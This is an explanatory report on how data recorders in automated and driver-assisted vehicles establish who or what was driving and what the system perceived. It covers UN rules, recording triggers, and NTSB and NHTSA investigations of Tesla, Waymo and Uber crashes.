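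A vehicle with no driver needs a somewhat different list, since there may be nobody on board to receive a takeover request. The UN's guidance for the DSSAD, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, includes when the ADS leaves its operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designed it for. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles also list messages between the ADS and a remote operator.

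Under Regulation 157, the DSSAD stores nothing about speed, braking or surroundings, so investigators must rely on the EDR for the car's motion. This works badly when the car hits a pedestrian too lightly to trigger the EDR. The DSSAD log would show that the ADS was on and that the car detected a collision, but neither recorder would have the car's speed.

### A recording around a trigger

The second layer fills much of this gap by saving time-series data (repeated readings of the same quantities) from before and after a trigger. Chen and Hynd describe its purpose as answering "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?", so that regulators can compare the system's behaviour with what they expected. This comparison is particularly useful to regulators under the new rules. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that these rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on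 the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the ADS is safe, and monitoring once the vehicles are on the road (minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

The triggers partly follow those of the EDR. A detected collision is a separate trigger, so the recorder should record impacts that barely change the vehicle's speed, if the vehicle detects them.

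The text sent to the UN forum in March 2026 left blank whether recorders had to store images. In April, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group on recorders made images mandatory for the seven seconds before the trigger and the seven seconds after it. The requirement is in Annex 8 of Regulation 185 and Annex 6 of the GTR.

At 40 km/h, the car that hits the cyclist covers 78 metres in seven seconds. The images would show the parked van well before the cyclist came into view about two seconds before impact. The investigator could look for the cyclist in them without relying on the software's list of what was there. A higher frame rate would let the investigator follow the cyclist more closely. A bicycle at 20 km/h moves 2.8 metres between images at two images a second, and 56 centimetres at ten.

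A seven-second recording would cover more than 90% of road departures from start to finish and over half of rear-end approaches, according to the timings NHTSA used to justify its 20-second EDR. It would cover few complete approaches to an intersection, which typically took 12 seconds or more.

Regulators also had to decide what counts as a "detected object". On 4 February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain submitted a proposal on the term and the precision of the recorded data (GlobalAutoRegs, *DSSAD*, 2026). The working group approved a definition the same month, according to the meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

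Such a definition matters because detection is a matter of degree. A radar may pick up a faint reflection for a tenth of a second, lose it and find it again, and the software may wait for several consistent readings before it treats the reflection as a cyclist. An investigator would want to know about a cyclist whose reflection the system picked up briefly and then discarded, but a strict definition would leave that out, while a loose one would fill the record with reflections from drain covers. If the system never detected the cyclist, no definition would help, and the images would be much more useful.

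Some newer systems may not produce a list of objects. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decision-making. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that these systems make it hard to see how a decision was made and to find the root cause of a crash. If the model turns camera images into steering commands without an intermediate object list, the DSSAD has no list to save. A manufacturer could add a separate detector to produce one, but its output might have little to do with why the car steered as it did.

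The detailed recording can also miss the decision that led to the crash. Suppose an ADS develops a fault and stops in a traffic lane, and another car runs into it four minutes later. The images would show a stationary car. The ADS decided to stop there long before the seven-second window, so any record of that decision would be in the event log. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in July 2026, experts drafting guidance on the rules agreed to defer to the next phase of work cases in which the chosen stopping place contributed to a collision. In September, Britain raised a related question about what the DSSAD should record after such a stop.

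Regulators also have not settled what each recorder should store. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in February the working group put off deciding what an EDR should store in a vehicle with an ADS until it had studied the overlap with the DSSAD. Some overlap is useful to investigators because they can check one recorder's speed data against the other's if the two measure speed separately. Agreement is much weaker evidence if both recorders take speed from the same wheel sensors.

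### The dispute over near misses

A trigger that requires a collision will miss crashes that a vehicle causes without touching anyone. If an ADS brakes hard for a shadow and the motorcyclist behind falls while swerving around the car, the car need not save a detailed recording because it hit nothing. The event log might show an emergency manoeuvre, but not the detection that made the ADS brake.

The European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision in November 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the proposal alongside a position paper on it from OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers worldwide, and CLEPA, which represents European suppliers. The working group left near misses for a second phase. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the group's March 2026 notes, the group called for clearer concepts and a clearer account of what recording near misses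 would contribute to safety.

Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. On its own, it is a poor trigger for recording. Two cars passing safely in opposite directions at 50 km/h each are closing at 100 km/h, so one second before they pass, the formula gives a time to collision of about one second. To avoid recording every oncoming car, the system has to predict whether the paths will meet, and the trigger then depends on the quality of that prediction.

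The same time to collision can also mean very different levels of danger. To avoid a stationary obstacle two seconds away, a car travelling at 10 km/h has to brake at 0.7 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. At 100 km/h it has to brake at 6.9 m/s², about as hard as tyres can manage on dry asphalt. The required braking, called the deceleration rate to avoid the crash, may therefore be a better trigger. The term appears in *In use monitoring of AVs Minimum Dataset Specification*, a report by the British transport research company TRL on the data needed to monitor automated vehicles.

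The European Commission has tested how well indicators of this kind identify danger, but it was assessing them as measures of ADS safety, not as recorder triggers. It used data from a large American study of everyday human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs lists an "area under the curve" of 0.832 for time to collision and 0.883 for the distance to the vehicle ahead. For a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, time to collision would indicate more danger in the crash about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

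Even at 83%, a trigger could save many unnecessary recordings, because normal driving is so much more common than crashing. If a trigger fired wrongly in 1% of ordinary ten-second stretches, a car that drives ten hours a day would save 36 unnecessary recordings a day. With ten images a second from each of six cameras, at 200 kilobytes an image, a 14-second recording takes up 168 megabytes, about 20,000 times the size of the longer EDR record that General Motors calculated for NHTSA. Six months of false alarms would fill about a terabyte. That may be tolerable in a robotaxi, which carries large storage anyway, but it would be expensive in a family car.

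Regulators could limit this problem by locking the recordings of collisions and letting near misses overwrite one another. The American EDR rule already allows something similar for mild events. But the recording of the motorcyclist's fall would count as a near miss, and at 36 false alarms a day, a memory that holds 50 recordings would overwrite it in less than a day and a half. Someone would have to learn of the fall and retrieve the data before then. This still seems better than never saving the data.

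### Triggers for trucks and buses

Choosing a trigger is harder for heavy vehicles, because a truck can destroy a car without slowing down much. If a 40-tonne truck travelling at 80 km/h runs into a stationary 1.5-tonne car and pushes it along, conservation of momentum gives a shared speed of 77 km/h. The truck has lost only 3 km/h, well below the 8 km/h change in speed that triggers a car's EDR.

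UN Regulation No. 169, on EDRs for heavy vehicles, therefore uses other triggers, including sudden deceleration, the activation of certain safety systems and the vehicle's last stop. The ADS rules take their trigger thresholds from the EDR, and OICA and CLEPA objected in May 2026 that these three triggers are unreliable signs of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises their paper, in which they warn that the recorded period may not come immediately before, during or after a crash. For example, a truck driver who hits a cyclist without noticing may drive on for ten minutes to a depot, and the last-stop trigger would then record the stop at the depot instead of the collision.

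The associations also think sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for detailed data that the vehicle must keep for several months, because trucks brake hard in ordinary traffic. They want to use detected collisions together with either airbag deployment, on trucks that have airbags, or a new trigger designed for the purpose. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the last changes to the DSSAD annex before the June vote dealt with images and did not add such a trigger.

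The industry's technical point is sound, but its remedy could miss some collisions. A truck's airbag is unlikely to fire when the truck hits a pedestrian or a small car, so saving the data would depend mostly on collision detection. If the truck's sensors missed a cyclist beside its rear wheels, they might also miss the impact, and no data would be saved.

Manufacturers and regulators had similarly disagreed over the next UN amendments on EDRs. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March 2026 the working group chose a rate of ten samples per second rather than two, despite industry's objections to the burden.

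### Recordings that survive a fire

Regulation 157 requires the data to be retrievable after an impact as severe as those in the UN's standard frontal and side crash tests, which take place at 50 to 56 km/h. Those tests do not expose the recorder to fire, which could still destroy the data. An aircraft's flight recorder has to withstand 1,100°C for an hour, but it relies on heavy insulation that would be costly to put in every car.

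The working group discussed fire-resistant storage in February 2026 but did not reach agreement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Data survival is now listed for a later round of EDR amendments, with a proposal due in April 2027. Under a plan from September, however, a new group on automated driving would take over responsibility for the DSSAD, and its own drafts are due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). An EDR could therefore gain fire protection some years before the DSSAD in the same car.

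Instead of relying on insulation to protect the data, a car could transmit it elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs notes that draft UN guidance allows for DSSAD data stored off the vehicle. This should work well for the event log, because a few bytes take almost no time to transmit. But a 168-megabyte recording would take over a minute on a mobile connection of 20 megabits a second, and a badly damaged car may lose its power or aerial before the transmission finishes.

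### Where a recorder is compulsory

The UN rules had passed a vote but had no legal force when news reports described them as adopted in June 2026. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 as a draft. It will count as adopted, and take effect the same day, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement object within six months. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and it will not bind a country that objects or opts out in time. The regulation covers cars, vans, trucks, buses and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Guidance on interpreting it may follow in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

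The 1958 agreement includes the European Union, Britain, Japan and Australia. Under it, countries that apply a regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell a vehicle in many markets after a single approval. The United States, Canada and China belong to a separate 1998 agreement, which is why regulators wrote the GTR. The UN forum adopted the GTR on 24 June, but it does not bind a country until that country writes it into national law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its safety standards in the coming years.

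| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | What it would save |
|---|---|---|
| **UN Regulation 157** | In force since 2021 | Event log |
| **UN Regulation 185** | Due to take effect at the end of January 2027 | Event log; motion, sensor information and images around a trigger |
| **GTR 26** | Adopted, but binding only through national law | As Regulation 185 |
| **EU Regulation 2022/1426** | In force for fully automated vehicles | Event log, including contact with a remote operator |
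| **China's GB 44497** | Compulsory since January 2026 | Event log; detailed data around a collision |
| **SAE J3197** | Voluntary | ADS data around a trigger, to supplement the EDR |

The European Union already had its own rules for driverless vehicles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They have applied to few vehicles because manufacturers had to use a scheme limited to 1,500 registrations of each type a year. An amendment in March 2026 made unlimited registrations possible, but only for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h (the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026)).

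China moved earlier than the UN on recorders, with a mandatory national standard that covers both an event log and detailed crash data. China's representative told UN colleagues in January 2026 that the country's wider ADS regulation follows the draft GTR but adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). A manufacturer selling the same car in China and Europe may therefore have to meet two related but different specifications.

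Voluntary standards can give manufacturers and investigators a common format. SAE's J3197 defines a minimum set of automated driving system data for a logger that supplements the event data recorder. IEEE's 1616.1, from 2023, is for data storage systems for automated driving. In the AHEAD data model, European accident specialists propose what future approval rules should require an automated vehicle's recorder to store.

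US federal law does not require a vehicle with an ADS to carry a DSSAD, or any other recorder of what the ADS detected and did. EDRs are also optional, and the federal rule on them does not cover the ADS's detections or decisions. The GTR has not changed this. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start the process of adopting a GTR in whole or in part, but a country that decides it cannot need only give its reasons in writing.

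NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance on ADS, which may cover data capture and reporting, and is taking comments until at least the end of July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also runs a programme under which companies report crashes involving ADS and some driver assistance systems. In 2026 it sought approval to continue this programme for three years with lighter requirements (NHTSA). The government can learn of a crash through the programme, but the programme does not require vehicles to store images or object lists.

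Some states require more. For autonomous vehicles that the public can use, California requires a separate mechanism that saves the automated system's sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. That is more than four times the UN's seven seconds of images, although the law does not specify a detailed list of data elements or a common format. After an identical crash in a state without such a law, investigators could have only an EDR and whatever the manufacturer had decided to log.

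## Who or what was driving

A DSSAD entry showing whether the ADS was on at impact is not enough to establish who or what was driving. The ADS can be on while a person controls the car's speed with the pedals, or it can switch off half a second before a crash after driving throughout the approach. Driver assistance systems raise the same problem, and most published investigations involve them.

### Engaged, commanded, executed and overridden

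A system is engaged from when someone switches it on until it switches off. It commands something when it sends an instruction, such as a request to brake at 6 m/s². The car executes the command when its brakes, motor or steering carry it out. A human overrides the system by using a control that takes priority over it.

A car may not do what its driving system commands. On ice with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.2, the tyres can slow a car by only about 2 m/s², so a command for 6 m/s² produces about a third of that deceleration. A brake failure could cause a similar shortfall. An investigator can tell the two apart from the wheel speeds, because braked wheels slip on ice, while wheels with no working brakes keep rolling at the speed of the car.

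A driver can override the ADS without switching it off. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) defines an override as a driver's input that takes priority "while the system is still active". A driver who brakes harder than the ADS takes over the car's deceleration, but the ADS switches off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. Otherwise, the ADS keeps steering. If the driver brakes more gently than the ADS, the ADS still sets the deceleration, although the EDR will record "brake on".

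The car does not always carry out the driver's input. The regulation lets an ADS weaken or suppress an input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision, so a driver may turn the wheel towards the next lane without the car moving there.

### Reading the pedals, steering and mode together

Investigators can largely work out whether the driver or the system was driving by comparing the system's mode with the driver's controls and the car's motion. For steering, they need both the angle and the torque. The steering angle is how far the wheel has turned, regardless of who or what turned it. The steering torque is the twisting force measured by a sensor at the steering column. If the system's motor turns the steering while the driver's hands are off the wheel, the angle changes but the torque stays close to zero. If the driver turns the wheel against the system, the torque rises.

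| System mode | Driver's controls | Car's motion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On** | No input | Slows as commanded | The system braked |
| **On** | No input | Slows less than commanded | The system braked, but the road or the brakes limited the effect |
| **On** | Accelerator fully pressed | Speeds up | The driver controlled the speed; the system may still have been steering |
| **Steering off, cruise control on** | Brief steering torque, then none | Drifts out of lane at a steady speed | The driver may have switched off the steering by accident |
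| **Off for the last half second** | No input until then | Steady until then | The system controlled the approach and the driver had only the last moment |

Steering wheel torque is poor evidence of attention because the weight of a resting hand can be enough to register. It shows that someone was probably touching the wheel, but an investigator would need cabin video to find out where that person was looking.

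### When the driver overrides a system that stays on

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a fatal crash in which the driver overrode the car's driver-assistance system. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, reached the end of a residential road where traffic has to turn right, went straight on and hit a house, killing a person inside. The driver had engaged Full Self Driving (Supervised), which despite its name only assists the driver. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver then pressed the accelerator to 100%, and the car was travelling at over 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed, where the speed limit was 30 mph.

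Judging only by whether the system was engaged at impact would attribute this crash to the system, although the driver set the speed with the accelerator. At 70 mph with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the tightest curve a car can follow has a radius of about 140 metres, far wider than an ordinary street corner. If the car was near that speed when it reached the turn, neither the driver nor the software could have steered it round.

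Shepardson (2026), in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, reports that the NTSB's findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash. They do as far as speed is concerned, but the pedal reading would be the same whether the driver wanted to go faster or mistook the accelerator for the brake. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report does not describe the steering commands that the system issued.

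### When the system switches off just before impact

The same test fails in the opposite direction when a system gives up control at the last moment. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, another driver-assistance system, hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact". A test based strictly on what was engaged at impact would count many of these crashes as manual driving.

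A driver could have done very little in that time. A car at 110 km/h covers about 31 metres in a second and needs about 68 metres to stop on dry asphalt, even if the driver brakes instantly.

NHTSA gave no reason for the aborts, so its finding doesn't show that Autopilot switches off before a crash to let Tesla deny it was in use, as some people have suspected. Drivers could have caused some of the aborts by acting late, since steering against Autopilot switches its steering off. Detailed data from 11 of the crashes showed that no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, but this doesn't rule out action in the last two seconds. NHTSA's figure is also an average, so Autopilot may have stopped much earlier in some crashes and not at all in others.

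In the same 11 crashes, the cars had detected the drivers' hands on the wheel. Nine drivers had received no warning to pay attention until the last minute before impact, and four had received none since they last engaged Autopilot. These drivers had passed the car's check that they were supervising, yet none had acted by two seconds before hitting a stationary vehicle.

A longer window captures crashes in which driver assistance was switched off just before impact. When NHTSA set up its crash-reporting programme in 2021, it counted driver assistance as involved if it had been in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. That window is sensible for choosing which crashes to examine, but too broad to establish who or what was in control. A driver might switch the system off, drive unassisted for 25 seconds, then run a red light and crash, and driver assistance would still count as involved.

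Sometimes only part of a system also switches off. Autopilot consists of Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and a cruise control that manages speed. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have cancelled Autosteer by accident, by pushing or resting on the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. During those seconds the cruise control was holding the speed and probably nobody was deliberately steering. A less detailed review of later reports found 56 more such crashes.

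NHTSA blamed a combination of inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design. Autopilot resisted a driver's attempt to adjust the steering and then switched Autosteer off, while the rival systems NHTSA tested paused their steering and resumed it automatically. An investigator needs separate records of the steering and speed functions to identify this kind of crash, because a single entry reading "Autopilot off" would suggest that the driver had taken over both.

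### The crash in Spring, Texas

Investigators sometimes have to establish whether anyone was driving. On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, near Houston, hit a tree and burned, killing the two men inside. A local constable said authorities were certain nobody had been driving, according to the Associated Press' *In fatal Tesla crash, 'no one' was driving, investigators say* (2021). They based this on where the bodies were found, one in the front passenger seat and the other in the back.

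Within a month, evidence suggested that someone had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021) reported in May that home security video showed the owner getting into the driver's seat and the other man into the front passenger seat. The car then travelled only about 550 feet (168 metres) before leaving the road. The NTSB also took a similar Tesla to the site and found that cruise control could be switched on there but Autosteer could not. If the driver's seat had been empty, nobody would have been steering.

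The fire had destroyed the car's main data storage and damaged its restraint control module, the airbag controller that contains the EDR. The NTSB sent the module to its recorder laboratory and the steering wheel to its materials laboratory. In October the NTSB (2021) announced that an impact had damaged the wheel, that both front seats had been occupied and that the car had reached 67 mph (108 km/h) in the last five seconds.

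CBS News' *NTSB solves mystery of deadly Tesla crash* adds details from the final report. The EDR showed that the driver's seat belt was fastened and that the accelerator had moved in a way "consistent with driver activity". The cruise control would have limited the car to 30 mph on that road, less than half the speed it reached. The NTSB concluded that the owner was in the driver's seat during the crash and moved to the back afterwards.

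No single piece of evidence proves that the owner was driving. A buckle sensor gives the same reading if someone fastens the belt across an empty seat, and the video did not cover the crash. The pedal data show that someone was pressing the accelerator, but not who. The bent steering wheel suggests that a body hit it from the driver's seat, which makes it much harder to argue that a passenger had reached across. The autopsy is also consistent with the owner driving, because smoke inhalation contributed to his death, so he was still breathing after the fire started and could have moved out of the driver's seat.

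The constable had assumed that the owner died where he had been sitting at impact. The EDR could not have recorded his move to the back, but it covered the seconds when someone was driving. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* attributes the crash to the driver's excessive speed and failure to control the car, because of alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines.

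### A takeover request, second by second

In the following invented example, a level 3 ADS is driving a car along a motorway at 100 km/h when it detects roadworks. A stationary truck blocks the lane beyond them. The times come from a detailed ADS log.

| Time | Entry | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.0 s** | Takeover request | The ADS asked for a driver and was still driving | Whether the person noticed |
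| **4.0 s** | Stronger warning | The ADS had escalated the request | Why the person had not responded |
| **7.2 s** | Hands on wheel | The car detected contact with the wheel | Whether the person was looking at the road |
| **8.1 s** | Emergency manoeuvre starts | The ADS commanded hard braking | How much the car slowed |
| **8.6 s** | Steering torque passes the override threshold | The driver was steering against the ADS | Whether the car turned |
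| **8.9 s** | ADS off, steering override | The ADS had stopped driving | Whether the driver could still change the outcome |
| **9.3 s** | Collision detected | The car had hit something | Exactly when contact began |

The takeover request does not transfer control. The United Nations regulation requires the ADS to keep driving until the person takes over or the ADS begins to stop the car. The ADS must strengthen the warning within four seconds of the request and, unless there is a severe fault, wait at least ten seconds before it begins the stop. A driver who steers 8.6 seconds after the request is therefore within the time the regulation allows, even though the car is 0.7 seconds from the truck.

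The ADS stays on for 0.3 seconds after the driver's steering passes the threshold, and during that time the driver and the ADS are both trying to control the car. This is not necessarily a fault, because the regulation allows an ADS to delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. Once the ADS is off, the driver has 0.4 seconds without it. If the car has slowed to 80 km/h, it covers about 9 metres in that time.

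Any braking after 8.9 seconds might still be automatic, because turning off the ADS must not turn off the car's separate emergency braking system. The investigator should check the brake-pedal entry before concluding that the driver was braking.

A DSSAD built to Regulation 157 would store only four of the seven entries: the request, the start of the emergency manoeuvre, the switch-off and the collision. It would show that the driver took over before the impact but, because it records times only to the second, not whether the gap was 0.4 or 0.9 seconds.

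Insurers often divide such a journey into three modes. Kreutner, Lauterwasser and Gwehenberger, in *Investigating Accidents Involving Highly Automated Vehicles*, a paper from the insurer Allianz, call them automated driving, a transfer phase and the driver in control. Here the transfer phase would run from the request to the switch-off at 8.9 seconds. This division is better than a choice between human and machine, but the transfer phase still combines more than eight seconds in which the ADS drove alone with 0.3 seconds in which the driver was steering against it. An investigator would need the torque data to separate the two periods.

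### Remote assistants and safety operators

A person elsewhere may influence what a driverless vehicle does without driving it. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the vehicle passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, without hurting anyone.

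The ADS was engaged throughout, it commanded the car to move off, and no human overrode it, so on those facts the ADS was driving. But the car had first stopped and sent a question to a person, who gave the wrong answer. A record of only the car's commands would omit this exchange and make the decision to move off look like a perception error.

The vehicle could store the question and the reply. To find out why the agent answered "No", investigators would also need to know what was on the agent's screen, how clear the picture was and how long it took to arrive. That information is more likely to be on the company's servers than in the car.

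Remote staff may also act after a crash. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo vehicle hit a student pedestrian and stopped in its lane. The NTSB reports that an agent then called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to move to the kerb. An investigator who arrived after the move and measured from the vehicle's position would have used the wrong stopping point. The car's log should show the move, but the emergency call would be in telephone records.

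When a person drives the vehicle remotely over a data link, the investigator needs to know when the person sent each command, when the vehicle received it and whether the vehicle carried it out. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car at 40 km/h travels 2.2 metres before it receives the command to brake.

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles distinguish remote intervention from driving. DGITM (2024), the French transport ministry's infrastructure and mobility directorate, quotes their definition, under which the remote operator "shall not drive" and the ADS continues to perform the driving task. The UN's new rules are less clear. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* summarises a proposal according to which the draft contained 19 references to remote functions but defined only one function, remote termination. Unless regulators define the others, one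 manufacturer could use a label for advice and another could use the same label for a direct command.

Test vehicles often have a safety operator in the driver's seat who is supposed to intervene when necessary. The vehicle can record the operator's pedal and steering inputs, but evidence of what distracted the operator may be elsewhere. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, police obtained records from the streaming service Hulu showing that a programme had been playing on the operator's phone until about the time of the crash.

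### Control and legal responsibility

The law may hold someone responsible for a car they were not controlling. The UN working party on automated vehicles treated control and liability as separate questions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working party agreed others may use data from the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) to decide liability, but that this is not the recorder's main purpose.

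A manufacturer may be held responsible for the design of a driver-assistance system even when the driver fails to supervise it properly. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA noted that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot because the system's controls might not be enough to keep drivers supervising it.

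In Germany, a person who activates an ADS at level 3 is still legally the driver while the system is steering. That person may look away from the road but must take over promptly when the system signals them to, or when it is obvious that they should. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is also liable for injuries the vehicle causes, even if not at fault. An injured person can therefore usually claim from the keeper's insurer without proving who or what had control.

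Who or what was in control matters more when the insurer tries to recover money from the manufacturer, or when the authorities want to punish the driver. Kreutner and colleagues give the example of a driver who is penalized for going 20 km/h over the limit while the ADS was driving. Without a record, the driver could not prove that the ADS was in control. The German Road Traffic Act requires cars with these systems to store the position and time of changes of control, along with takeover requests and faults.

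In Great Britain, once the relevant parts of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 are in force, the person in the driver's seat will be a "user-in-charge" and will generally not commit an offence through the way the car drives itself. The user loses this protection if they have not taken over within a set period after a takeover request. The company behind the system will answer to the regulator for how the car drives itself. An injured person can claim from the vehicle's insurer, which can then claim against whoever was responsible.

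The driver in the motorway example would therefore face different questions in the two countries. A German court might ask whether 8.6 seconds was prompt enough, or whether the roadworks should have been obvious sooner. A British court would first ask whether the set period had run out. If it was ten seconds, the user-in-charge was still protected while the ADS drove towards the truck, and the prosecution would have to base its case on the 0.4 seconds after the ADS switched off.

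## What the automated system perceived

Knowing that the ADS was driving does not explain why it drove as it did. A car may hit a cyclist without braking because its software missed the cyclist, mistook the bicycle for part of a parked van, or detected the cyclist but predicted that the bicycle would stop. The car moves the same way in each case, so investigators have to follow the data through the software, from the sensors to the brakes, to tell these failures apart.

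### From sensor data to a command

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) divides automated driving into layers. Localisation works out where the vehicle is on a digital map. Perception finds and identifies the things around it and predicts how they will move. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns them into steering, braking and acceleration. A separate management layer handles faults and data logging. Machine learning dominates every layer up to planning, so an investigator usually cannot find the cause of a perception error by reading the program's rules.

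Perception takes several steps, which the table shows for a cyclist who rides out from behind a parked van. The last column is only a guide, because each company decides what goes into its ADS log.

| Step | What it produces | What may remain after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensing** | Images, radar reflections and lidar points, some of them from the bicycle | ADS log, if the company keeps raw data; images in a DSSAD built to the new UN rules |
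| **Detection** | A group of points or pixels that seems to be one object | ADS log, perhaps only for objects that later steps accepted |
| **Classification** | A label, such as "bicycle" | Object list |
| **Tracking** | A link between the object's successive positions, which gives its speed and direction | Object list |
| **Prediction** | One or more paths the cyclist might take | ADS log, if the company saves predictions |
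| **Planning** | A path and speed for the car | ADS log |
| **Control** | A command, such as braking at 6 m/s² | ADS log |
| **Motion** | The car slows | EDR, DSSAD and ADS log |

An error at one step carries into the next. If detection merges a bicycle with a stopped van, tracking gives the combined object a speed of zero, prediction keeps it in place, and planning does not slow the vehicle. The later steps have all worked correctly on bad input. Investigators therefore look for the earliest step with a wrong output, which they can find only if the log includes the intermediate outputs.

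TRL has developed a framework for this kind of comparison, using the detailed data that a DSSAD records around a trigger. According to Chen and Hynd, it can reveal inconsistencies between the ADS's planned actions, its actual actions and the safety claims made for it. TRL's collision investigators helped sort the possible data into "must haves" and "nice to haves", and the team wrote worked examples of plausible incidents to justify each item.

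To apply the framework to a crash, an investigator compares what was in view, what the ADS observed, what it decided and what the vehicle did. If a cyclist was in view but the ADS observed only a van, the fault lies in perception. If the ADS observed the cyclist and decided to carry on, the investigator should look at prediction and planning. If it decided to brake and the car did not slow, the brakes or the road surface may be to blame. Evidence of what was in view must come from a source other than the object list.

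### The Tempe crash

Investigators could make all of these comparisons after the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, because Uber gave them an unusually full ADS log. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS was travelling at about 72 km/h on a dry road with street lighting. The SUV hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. It carried a roof-mounted lidar, eight radars and several cameras, and a safety operator sat in the driver's seat. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

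| Time before impact | Speed | ADS's classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5.6 s** | 71 km/h | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted |
| **5.2 s** | 72 km/h | Unknown object (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| **4.2 s** | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| **3.9 s** | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the SUV's left |
| **3.8–2.7 s** | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
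| **2.6 s** | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| **2.5 s** | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| **1.5 s** | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path; ADS plans to steer round it |
| **1.2 s** | 70 km/h | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; too late to steer round; ADS suppresses braking |
| **0.2 s** | 65 km/h | Bicycle | Still in the SUV's path; ADS sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
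| **0.02 s** | 63 km/h | No change recorded | Operator steers, which switches off the ADS |

The ADS detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away, and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It then had only one position, which is not enough to calculate a speed, so it usually treated her as stationary.

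Judging by the lane widths, she walked roughly 9 metres between the first detection and the impact, or about 1.6 metres a second. If the software had kept her earlier positions and extended the line through them, it should have predicted well before the last two seconds that she would cross the SUV's lane. Instead it had to start again several times. For example, the classification stayed the same between 4.2 and 3.9 seconds before impact, but she would have moved only about half a metre in that time.

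The software's assumptions about where road users were going made this worse. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, so even when it had a short history of her movement, it predicted that she would pass to the SUV's left. It made no assumption about where an unknown object was going, and ignored the object unless it was directly in the SUV's way. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the designers had made no specific provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted such a crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

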